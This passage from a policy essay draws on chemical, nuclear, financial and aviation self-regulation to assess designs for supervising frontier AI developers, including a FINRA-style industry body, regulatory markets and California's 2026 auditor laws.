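King and Lenox (2000) tested for both in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*. They used the toxic-release reports that factories must file with the US Environmental Protection Agency, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the companies took part in Responsible Care. King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much each facility would normally release for its size and part of the industry, and scored it by how far it was above or below that amount.

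King and Lenox found that members polluted more than comparable companies when the programme began. After 1990 the rest of the industry began improving faster, but members improved no faster than before. In one analysis, members reduced their relative pollution significantly more slowly than non-members. That difference was no longer statistically significant after controlling for fixed differences between companies, so King and Lenox were cautious about saying that the programme made members worse, but more confident that it hadn't made them better.

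Another possible explanation is that members reported their pollution more honestly, which would have made them look dirtier at the start. The programme may also have helped indirectly by drawing attention to companies that hadn't joined. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but Lenox attributed this mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

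Later research on the years 1988 to 2001 estimated that members' plants released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants outside the programme.

The results for accidents were better. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented between 0.7 and 3 serious accidents per 100 plants each year, depending on the statistical method. They counted an accident as serious if it killed someone or put three people in hospital. Perhaps the results were better because an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while pollution mostly harms other people. If so, self-regulation works best against dangers that a company already has a reason to prevent.

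### Did outside certification help?

The association later replaced its codes with a new management system and, from 2005, required members to have an outsider certify that they followed it. King believes his research with Lenox helped improve the programme, according to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*.

But two studies of the change found no clear benefit. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members' and non-members' emissions at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents at 1,136 facilities. The studies could have missed a small benefit, but they should have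 detected a large one.

This result is evidence against relying on audits alone to make AI safe. One plausible explanation is that the certifiers mainly checked whether a company had a proper management system, which it can have without cutting its emissions. In the Gujarat experiment, where better audits did reduce pollution, the auditors measured chimney emissions. An AI audit that confirms only that a developer has a safety framework would be more like the chemical industry's audits.

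Responsible Care still exists. The American Chemistry Council (2026), formerly the Chemical Manufacturers Association, reports that Canada's chemical association agreed in February 2026 to adopt the American certification model. The council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that members have reduced hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. Without a comparison with non-members, we can't tell whether the programme contributed to that reduction.

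The failure may not carry over to AI, because there are few frontier developers and rivals and journalists watch each one closely. A small chemical company could neglect its promises without anyone noticing. But AI companies don't have to file anything like the toxic release reports, so researchers might not be able to tell if they kept their promises as poorly as the chemical companies did.

### Nuclear power: inspection by peers

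After the Three Mile Island nuclear accident in March 1979, a panel appointed by President Carter recommended an industry safety body, and US reactor operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation* reports that by 2010 INPO was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every two years.

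INPO's teams include experienced staff from other companies' plants, who can recognize a badly run control room. The teams spend days watching people work, and INPO then rates the plant. It keeps the ratings from the public but shares them with the industry's chief executives, so an executive whose plant is rated poorly has to face peers who know about it.

Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, an insurer that the operators own jointly, also considers the ratings when it sets their premiums. No law requires a company to join INPO, but Jack Devanney, a writer who favours nuclear power, says it would be nearly impossible to insure a plant outside it.

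Operators also have a direct financial interest in one another's safety. Under the Price-Anderson Act, the law on nuclear liability, all of them may have to pay an extra premium after an accident at any plant, according to a Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) report to Congress. For example, if an accident cost $2 billion more than the plant's own insurance covered, and 100 reactors shared the difference equally (invented figures), each reactor's operator would owe $20 million, even if it had done nothing wrong and its reactor was a thousand miles away. A second serious accident might also have turned the public against nuclear power. The title of Rees's book about INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), refers to this situation.

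The NRC's power to shut down plants backed up peer pressure. King and Lenox report that INPO twice gave the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC then ordered a shutdown in one of these cases. They cite Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet".

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why INPO needed the backing of a government regulator, the NRC. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years without getting it to change. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO's president then wrote a scathing letter to the owner's board, and the company's top executives soon left.

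American reactors have become much more reliable since 1979. They have far fewer emergency shutdowns and now produce about 90% of their maximum possible output, up from less than 60% in 1980. Rees considers INPO's self-regulation a surprising success. INPO's leaders, who were not neutral, made the same case to the commission investigating the oil spill, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

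INPO doesn't deserve all the credit, because the NRC also tightened its rules and stationed inspectors at the plants. Even together, the two can miss a serious problem. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost all the way through the lid of the reactor vessel. The damage had developed over years, during which both INPO and the NRC had inspected the plant.

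People who want to copy INPO usually want to keep a strong government regulator as well. The oil spill commission recommended that the oil industry police itself better as a supplement to government oversight, and its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said that any new body would be in addition to strong federal regulation. INPO still works alongside the NRC and wrote a section of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026.

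Competition is the main reason to doubt that INPO's success would carry over to AI. In INPO's early years, most electricity companies had a local monopoly, and a state regulator set their prices. A company in Ohio could teach one in Georgia how to run a reactor safely without losing customers. AI developers compete for the same customers, staff and investors, and sharing a safety method may reveal how a model works. They also don't have to pay for one another's accidents.

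### Finance: a private regulator with public powers

The United States has relied on supervised self-regulation in finance since 1934. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), founded in 2007 through a merger of older bodies, is a private organisation that regulates more than 3,000 brokerage firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, supervises FINRA.

According to Thomas, a firm that wants to trade securities for customers has to join FINRA, so it can't escape the rules by resigning. FINRA writes the rules, subject to the SEC's approval. Minor changes take effect as soon as FINRA publishes them, but the SEC has 60 days to reverse them. Larger changes first need public comment and SEC approval, which often takes a few months. Members' fees fund FINRA's $1.3 billion budget, and most of its directors must come from outside the industry.

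FINRA inspects its members and investigates suspected violations. It can fine a firm, make it compensate customers, suspend it or bar it permanently. The firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court. Responsible Care had no such inspections, investigations, penalties or appeals.

Even so, powerful members have sometimes got away with a lot. In 1994 two economists noticed that dealers on the Nasdaq stock market almost never quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar, such as $10⅛ or $10⅜. Using only even eighths raises the minimum gap between a dealer's buying and selling prices from 12.5 cents to 25 cents, so an investor who buys and then sells 1,000 shares loses at least $250 to the dealer instead of $125. FINRA's predecessor both ran the market and was supposed to police it. Thomas notes that the SEC responded by requiring a more diverse board, with seats reserved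 for the public.

Bernie Madoff's fraud was far larger. He paid earlier investors with later investors' money for years, until he confessed in December 2008. His customers' statements showed about $65 billion, most of which had never existed. FINRA and its predecessor had regularly examined his brokerage business, but he ran the fraud through his investment advisory business, which they had no authority to regulate. A review for FINRA's board concluded in 2009 that the examiners had still missed chances to investigate further.

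The SEC, the government supervisor, did no better. Its inspector general found that the agency had received six substantial complaints about Madoff since 1992 and had never investigated him competently, although it had the authority to do so. A public agency that oversees a private regulator is useful only if it acts on the information it receives.

Madoff's case also shows that a regulator's effectiveness depends heavily on what it has authority over. FINRA had no authority over Madoff's advisory business, and an AI overseer with authority over released models but not over testing would have had the same problem with July's break-ins. FINRA later set up an office for whistleblowers.

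It is hard to say how well FINRA works overall. Every brokerage firm has to belong, so researchers can't compare members with non-members as King and Lenox did. Thomas reports that the SEC has repeatedly reviewed this kind of regulation and concluded that its expertise, flexibility and low cost outweigh its weaknesses. But the SEC was partly judging its own arrangement, and replacing FINRA would give the SEC a lot more work.

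FINRA's strongest penalty, shutting a firm down, might not work against a frontier developer. If FINRA closes one of its 3,000 firms, the customers can move to another. When the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June, hospitals and companies in other countries lost access too. A regulator might hesitate to impose a penalty like that, and the developer would know it. Thomas argues, probably correctly, that a dozen or so AI companies would be easier to supervise than thousands of brokers, but he admits that each would have far more political influence.

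### Aviation: Boeing's employees as government inspectors

No airliner can carry passengers in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design. The FAA doesn't have enough engineers to check every part, so it authorises some of a manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. Boeing had about 1,500 employees in this role when it developed the 737 MAX. Boeing paid them and decided their promotions, and the FAA office that oversaw them had fewer than 50 people.

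The Boeing 737 MAX had new software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading triggered it on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and 189 people died. In March 2019, the same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, killing another 157.

Several official inquiries blamed the certification process as well as the design. A panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign regulators reported in October 2019 that the FAA hadn't known enough about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's checks were adequate. Boeing had made the software more powerful during development, but some FAA staff who needed to know about the change were unaware of it.

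In its final report, in September 2020, the House transportation committee described how a Boeing test pilot in a simulator in 2012 had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and had judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA had known about this but hadn't told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of such employees who responded said they had experienced undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

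The FAA also failed to use its power to ground the MAX after the first crash. Its analysts estimated then that without a fix the plane could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency reminded pilots how to respond and let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. It grounded the MAX only after the second crash, and later than most other countries did.

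Delegation does not always fail. The FAA has delegated work to manufacturers for decades, and American airlines went almost 16 years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a major fatal crash. An engineer who designed a part may also understand it better than any government inspector. When Congress reformed the system in December 2020, it kept delegation but required the FAA to approve the individual employees who do the delegated work and banned manufacturers from interfering with that work.

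The MAX is an imperfect guide to AI because the FAA already had detailed standards and decades of experience when it handed work over to Boeing, and AI regulators have never had much of either. The FAA gradually gave up knowledge it could in principle have kept, whereas an AI regulator that delegated its checks from the beginning might never learn enough to notice a bad check.

### Which conditions went with success?

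| | Responsible Care before 2005 | INPO | FINRA | Boeing's delegated checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Was membership compulsory? | Only for members of the trade association | In practice, because of insurance | Yes, by law | Certification was compulsory, but there was no industry body to join |
| Were there sanctions? | Expulsion, never used by 2000 | Poor ratings, higher premiums, a report to the NRC | Fines, suspensions and permanent bars | The FAA could refuse certification or withdraw the delegation |
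| Could a public authority step in? | Not to enforce the codes | Yes, the NRC | Yes, the SEC | Yes, the FAA |
| Did one firm's accident hurt all? | Yes, through reputation | Yes, through reputation and extra premiums | Partly, through lost trust | Not much; Airbus sold the main alternative |
| What happened? | No improvement in pollution over non-members, but probably fewer accidents | Much more reliable plants | Routine enforcement, but major frauds missed | 346 deaths in two crashes |

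The nuclear industry, which had the best result, met all four conditions, but none of them guarantees success. Finance and aviation had sanctions and a public authority, and their overseers still failed badly. The Bhopal disaster hurt the whole chemical industry, yet companies could benefit from Responsible Care's good name while leaving the expensive improvements to others.

Who did the checking and what they checked may explain the results better. INPO sent people from outside the company to watch the plant itself, and their findings had consequences. The early members of Responsible Care graded themselves, FINRA examined the wrong part of Madoff's business, and Boeing's checkers were its own employees. King and Lenox similarly suggest that self-regulation needs sanctions from "informed outsiders". The disappointing results of certification after 2005 suggest that the outsiders also have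 to check the thing that causes the harm.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) looked at seven American systems for enforcing security standards in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. The systems worked less well when they lacked capable leadership, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance or a way to enforce it. This conclusion comes from case studies and interviews, and concerns security more than safety.

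Industries can sometimes manage without a public authority when nobody gains by cheating. Hadfield and Freedman, in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance*, point out that American railroads agreed on time zones and track width themselves. Once the other railroads share a standard, a company only hurts itself by using a different one. Safety is harder to manage this way because a company can save money by quietly doing less than it promised.

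Four cases are too few to establish which conditions matter most, because four yes-or-no conditions can combine in 16 ways and four industries can cover at most four of them. The cases are also well known because of how they turned out, as with INPO's success and the MAX crashes. A study of aviation that ended in 2017 would probably have counted delegation as a success. Only Responsible Care has a good comparison group, so the best-supported finding is that promises without outside checks or penalties did little about harm that fell mainly on other people.

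It is even harder to tell good oversight from luck when disasters are rare. If an industry has a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, it has about a 90% chance of getting through ten years without one, even if its overseers do nothing. The nuclear industry can at least count emergency shutdowns between accidents, but AI developers have no agreed list of near misses to count.

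## How could government supervise private oversight?

A public agency could supervise private overseers of AI in at least three ways. Under supervised self-regulation, every frontier developer must join one industry body, which writes and enforces rules that the agency can change or reject. In a regulatory market, the government decides what results it wants and licenses several private regulators, which compete for developers' business. Under a system of licensed verifiers, the government approves auditors but doesn't necessarily require developers to hire one. California adopted a voluntary version of this system in September 2026. The other two designs are still proposals.

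### One industry body with binding rules

Thomas bases his plan on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. Congress would create a new agency and make every developer above a certain size join an industry body. He would make the Frontier Model Forum that body. Most leading developers already belong to it, but it can't compel them to do anything.

Each developer would have a seat on the body's board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency. Developers would also lend the body research and safety staff to help write its audit rules. Members' fees would cover all the body's costs, so it could match industry salaries without asking Congress for money each year. Its rules might set a minimum testing period before release, or a minimum share of revenue to spend on safety. Small rule changes, such as replacing an outdated test, would take effect immediately,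 though the agency could suspend them.

Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) links to Thomas's article and proposes a similar body, called a frontier AI regulatory organization (FARO). The Commerce, Treasury or Energy Department could supervise it, and its staff could have security clearances. At first the FARO might cover developers of models trained with 10<sup>26</sup> operations, until someone wrote a better test based on what a model can do.

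But Google's body would do much less than Thomas's, at least at first. Each developer would write its own safety framework and attest before each major release that it had complied. An outside auditor could check this once a year, but Walker called these audits "voluntary" when announcing the plan. The white paper says developers could later have to submit their models to audits against technical standards, but it gives no date for this and lists no penalties.

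Google would also limit auditors to a predefined set of documents, such as model cards, the summaries that developers publish with their models. A developer could respond to the findings before the auditor finished the report, and the final version would go only to the FARO. Some of this is reasonable, since a leaked audit could help a thief. But an auditor who reads only what the developer has prepared will rarely discover what it left out, and the public wouldn't learn what the auditor found.

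The Trump administration's earlier plan for an industry body had stalled by August, but in October *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reported that Jay Clayton, who chairs the Super Intelligence Force, may let industry leaders set one up for safety and security standards. Without an act of Congress, though, a developer could refuse to join, or leave when it faced a penalty.

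AI executives have also offered to develop common standards with the G7 governments. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* recommends including government and civil society in the process and making the standards enforceable. Those two changes would bring a voluntary standards group much closer to Thomas's plan.

### A market for private regulators

Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, start from two problems. Governments lack the technical skill to turn a demand such as "make AI safe" into workable tests. Industry has the skill, but nobody elected it to decide how much risk the public should accept. (Clark works at Anthropic.)

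One proposal is for the government to set the required outcome and for private regulators to decide how to achieve it. The outcome can be a number, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions, or a principle, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents in self-driving cars. To get a government licence, which it needs to operate, a private regulator must show that its methods produce the required outcome. The government audits it afterwards. Companies must buy the services of a licensed regulator but can choose which one.

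Hadfield and Clark expect competition to produce better ways of regulating. A private regulator of banks, for example, could build AI tools that continually sample a bank's transactions, and then require its client banks to connect to them. Hadfield and Clark doubt that governments would build such tools themselves.

A private regulator could also work in many countries if each one licensed it. A small country without its own testing laboratory could then accept a check that the regulator had carried out elsewhere. Hadfield and Freedman similarly suggest that governments could let a model into their markets only if a verifier from a trusted network had checked it.

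The design works best when the government can count the harm. For example, it can compare two regulators of self-driving cars by their clients' accident rates. It can't do this for AI-assisted pandemics, because the target is zero pandemics and even an ineffective regulator would probably meet it for years. Thomas also objects that the government would have to develop and run its own tests to find out whether the private regulators' results are valid, which would duplicate the work it was trying to delegate. He would either let one industry body do the audits or have auditors check procedures, which are easier to verify. The chemical industry's experience with certification is a good reason to be wary of procedural audits.

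### What California enacted

Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a category of approved auditor called an independent verification organization, and AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors in general.

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the state's Government Operations Agency to decide by January 2028 how auditors can qualify and when they should lose their status. The agency must consider auditors' expertise, conflicts of interest and independence from the companies they assess. Developers can pay auditors at market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result. Each auditor must report annually on its methods and any relevant changes to its funding.

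The law doesn't require anyone to hire a verifier, and it doesn't set the outcomes that Hadfield and Clark want governments to set. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) describes a June version that would have created a seven-member commission to write safety standards. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that seven people couldn't have enough expertise for every industry that uses AI. The final law has no commission and directs the agency to consider existing standards and consult working groups.

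Those groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. This partly answers Thomas, who complained in April that the bill gave developers no direct role in setting standards. His other complaint, that a voluntary system can't stop developers from competing on speed at the expense of safety, still applies.

AB 1405 is stricter with auditors. From January 2029, anyone who sells or conducts audits of the controls that an AI system needs to comply with California law must register first. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors can't assess their own work or negotiate for a job with a client during the audit. Anyone who had a material role in the audited work as the client's employee must wait 12 months before auditing it. An earlier version also barred auditors from joining a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final law lets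 them accept a job as soon as the audit ends.

The auditor must describe in its report any important gaps in the evidence or access it received. This would help readers judge how far to trust the audit, but the law requires the auditor to give the report only to the client. An auditor who breaks the rules can lose its registration, and the agency can refer the case to the attorney general.

### The liability benefit disappeared

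An early draft of SB 813 gave developers a strong reason to seek certification. According to the legislative summaries in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), if a certified model injured someone or damaged property, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care. The presumption was rebuttable, so a plaintiff could still have won by proving the developer had been careless.

The enacted law doesn't include that benefit, and the committee's description of the June version doesn't mention it. Under the law, an audit carried out under an identified standard is only "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. Suppose a hospital sues a developer over a cyberattack. Under the early draft, a certified developer would have started the case with an advantage. Now the developer can tell the court about its audit, which it could probably have done without the law, and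 the court decides how much the audit matters.

Dropping the presumption kept developers from buying legal protection from a lenient certifier, which would have left victims to prove that the certifier was wrong. But it also left developers with much less reason to pay for a demanding audit that no law requires, though insurers or large customers might still ask for one. The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's author, calls the result a "voluntary flexible framework".

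Lawmakers elsewhere are trying other incentives. Hadfield and Freedman (who heads Fathom, the group that sponsored SB 813) report that a bill in Ohio keeps the presumption of reasonable care. The discussion draft that Representatives Obernolte and Trahan released in June would have required large developers to hire auditors licensed by CAISI. CAISI would also have received the audit results and referred problems to the attorney general.

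Ball's plan for private governance offers developers an even stronger incentive, a liability shield for joining a certified body. As Thomas describes it, if one member's failure leads the government to decertify the body, all members can lose the shield. That gives them a reason to watch one another, as nuclear operators do. But Thomas points out that the plan also allows bodies with very few members, which would have little peer pressure.

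### One dangerous model under each design

Suppose Model X scores 60% on a test of practical work with viruses, and the threshold for danger is 50%. The developer wants to release the model anyway because it believes its filters will block dangerous requests.

| Question | Thomas's industry body | Google's body, at first | Regulatory market | California's laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the test? | The industry body | The developer | The private regulator, to meet the government's target | The developer |
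| Who checks the result? | The industry body, which requires further tests | The developer, with a yearly audit of its procedures | The private regulator | An auditor, if the developer hires one |
| Who can stop the release? | The industry body, or the agency through a court | Not specified | The private regulator, if its licence allows it | Only the developer |
| What if the company refuses? | Suspension of the model, fines or a ban on operating | Not specified | Penalties from the private regulator, and no legal release without one | A fine under SB 53 if it broke its own framework |

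Under Thomas's plan, the developer would have to submit additional safety tests before release. If the results were inadequate, it would have to improve its safeguards or withhold the model. If it released Model X without finishing the process, the industry body could suspend the model and impose fines with the force of federal law. Thomas suggests that the agency could also have the power to sue if the industry body did nothing. That power would matter if the other members were reluctant to punish a company whose vote they might need in the future.

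Under Google's version, a developer could release Model X to the public long before anyone outside the company reviewed the decision. For example, it could release the model in January and not have its annual audit until December. The auditor might also conclude that the company had followed its framework, because the framework allowed the release.

In a regulatory market, if one private regulator refused to approve Model X, the developer might take it to another. Sometimes this would be right, since a single regulator can make mistakes. But if each of five regulators had an independent 20% chance of wrongly approving the model, a developer that could try all five would have about a 67% chance of getting at least one approval. The government would need to require the second regulator to review the first one's evidence and explain any disagreement.

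The outcome in California depends mostly on what the developer has already promised. If its published framework says it won't release a model above the threshold, SB 53 requires it to keep that promise or openly change it. If the framework allows release with filters, neither of the new laws prevents the release. Even if a verifier wrote a damning report, the developer could keep it confidential and release the model the same day.

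### Raising the penalty in steps

A regulator that can only send letters or shut a company down will often find letters too weak and a shutdown too drastic. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the legal scholar Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite argued that a regulator should begin with persuasion and, if a company keeps refusing to comply, escalate through warnings and fines to revoking its licence. When the company cooperates, the regulator should become more lenient again. Persuasion should settle most cases, because companies know that harsher penalties will follow if it fails.

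The American government had few intermediate options when it acted against Anthropic in June 2026. A regulator with a full range of penalties could have set a deadline for a better filter, restricted only the dangerous functions in the meantime, and fined the company if it missed the deadline.

Gradually escalating penalties work better for a late report or a missing document than for Model X. Once someone has used a model to make a pathogen, a harsher penalty for the next release does not undo the harm. For the most serious dangers, the regulator should therefore be able to stop the release first and escalate other penalties afterwards.

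Mitch and colleagues include graduated penalties in the strictest of four models they propose for AI security, which means protecting models against theft, misuse and tampering. They rate the models as follows:

| Model | Level of security | Likelihood of compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards that the government enforces | High | High | High |
| Authorisation for developers that sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
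| Voluntary certification by an industry consortium | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are informed judgments, not measurements. They don't directly cover supervised self-regulation, because the consortium in the third row has voluntary membership and no public supervisor. Thomas's plan would probably rate higher for compliance and would certainly be more burdensome.

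The authorisation model is useful because the government could create it through its purchasing rules, without a new law from Congress. A developer that refused to comply would lose federal customers. That might persuade a company with large government contracts to comply, but it would not affect one that sold only to the public.

### A regulator with a dozen members

An AI industry body might have only a dozen members. If all twelve had a seat on its board, independent directors would need 13 seats to outvote them. Thomas wants strong independent representation but doesn't specify a majority like FINRA's.

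Even honest members would have conflicts of interest. When the board considered Model X, eleven of the voting companies would be competitors of its developer. They could gain by blocking a good product, or approve a dangerous one in the hope of similar treatment later. Barring members from voting on individual releases would prevent both, and members could still use their expertise to help write the general rules.

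Thomas replies that a dozen companies are easier to watch than thousands of brokers. This is fairly convincing for public conduct such as releases, but less so for what happens inside a laboratory, which even a famous company can keep secret. He also recommends protecting whistleblowers and having an agency that is willing to intervene.

### Verifiers who compete to be lenient

A developer choosing between two verifiers has a reason to prefer the easier one. In an early version of their proposal, *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), Clark and Hadfield warned that private regulators might help companies "cheat on government goals". But they argued that competitors would have a reason to expose a regulator that cheated, and that a government might have to watch only five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies.

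The second reply doesn't help much with frontier AI, because there are only about a dozen developers. The small number also makes each client more valuable to a verifier. If five verifiers shared twelve developers equally, each would have two or three clients, and losing one would cost it at least a third of its business.

The government could try to reward private regulators for being strict. *Both eyes open* (2023) uses game theory to study how to do this, and finds that paying a bounty for catching unsafe behaviour can backfire. Developers learn which regulators are strict and behave well with them, so the strict regulators catch nobody and earn nothing. The paper recommends paying regulators by default, but withholding the money when the government finds that they missed unsafe behaviour.

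Suppose, with invented figures, that a careful check costs a verifier $2 million more than a careless one, and that developers cut corners only when their verifier is careless. If the government offers a $5 million bounty for finding violations, neither verifier finds any, so the careful one ends up $2 million worse off. If the government instead pays $5 million by default, the careful verifier keeps $3 million after the extra cost, and the careless one keeps all $5 million unless the government discovers what it missed. Being careful then pays better only if the chance of discovery is above 40%.

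Revoking the careless verifier's licence would greatly strengthen the incentive to be careful. If the licence were worth another $45 million in future profits, a chance of discovery just over 4% would be enough. The chance would have to be higher if leniency also attracted new clients.

According to the California committee's analysis, Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework proposed public or pooled funding as another remedy, so that evaluators wouldn't depend financially on any one developer. The Gujarat experiment gives this idea some support, but with pooled funding alone, a developer could still choose a verifier with a reputation for being lenient.

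### Can Congress give this power to a private body?

American courts limit how far Congress can hand public power to private organisations, a principle known as the private nondelegation doctrine. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let some coal producers and miners set working conditions for the rest of the industry. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*, it upheld a revised law under which private boards proposed coal prices and a government commission set them.

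Thomas would satisfy the doctrine by giving the agency the final say over both rules and enforcement. A dispute over horse racing shows why the agency's exact powers matter. Congress let a private authority write national safety rules for the sport, which the Federal Trade Commission could reject only if they conflicted with the statute. A federal appeals court held this arrangement unconstitutional in 2022, and within weeks Congress gave the commission power to change the rules itself. An AI agency that could only approve or reject the industry's proposals might face the same challenge.

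Enforcement is harder to arrange, because a dangerous release may require action within hours. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), another appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because expulsion would have put the firm out of business. A court might allow a suspension of Model X before government review, since its developer would stay in business. But a ban on the whole company would probably have to wait for the agency's review.

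The safest arrangement would be for the industry body to recommend an emergency suspension and the agency to order it. The agency would then need officials who can understand the evidence and decide quickly, so it would lose some of the advantage of delegating. A private regulator in a regulatory market would raise similar problems if it could fine its clients. California's verifiers hardly raise them because they can't issue orders.

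### Who checks the private overseers?

All three designs still need a competent public agency. An agency that can't hire enough experts to test models may also struggle to tell a good private test from a bad one. CAISI's small budget and loss of independence in 2026 suggest this is a serious problem in the United States.

However, checking a sample takes much less work than checking everything. If twelve developers each released four major models a year, private overseers would have 48 releases to assess. A government agency would repeat about 19 of those checks a year at a rate of 40%, or about two at 4%. Both figures assume that a repeat would always reveal a careless check. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, so even a small agency could probably manage two repeats a year, and perhaps 19. It would need the same access to each model that the private overseer had, which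 CAISI can't currently demand.

Funding the supervising agency is easier than keeping it independent. Developers' fees could pay for both the agency and the industry body, much as California will charge auditors enough to run its register. But fees wouldn't protect the agency from a president who wanted a particular answer, or from staff who hoped to work for the companies later.

Ayres and Braithwaite proposed a partial safeguard against a weak or captured regulator. They would give public interest groups the same information as the regulator, a seat in its negotiations with companies, and the right to bring a case if the regulator failed to act. Some test results on pathogens are too dangerous to share so widely, but a few experts with security clearance from outside government and industry could see them. If the agency allowed the release of Model X despite a failed test, one of those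 experts could challenge the decision in court.
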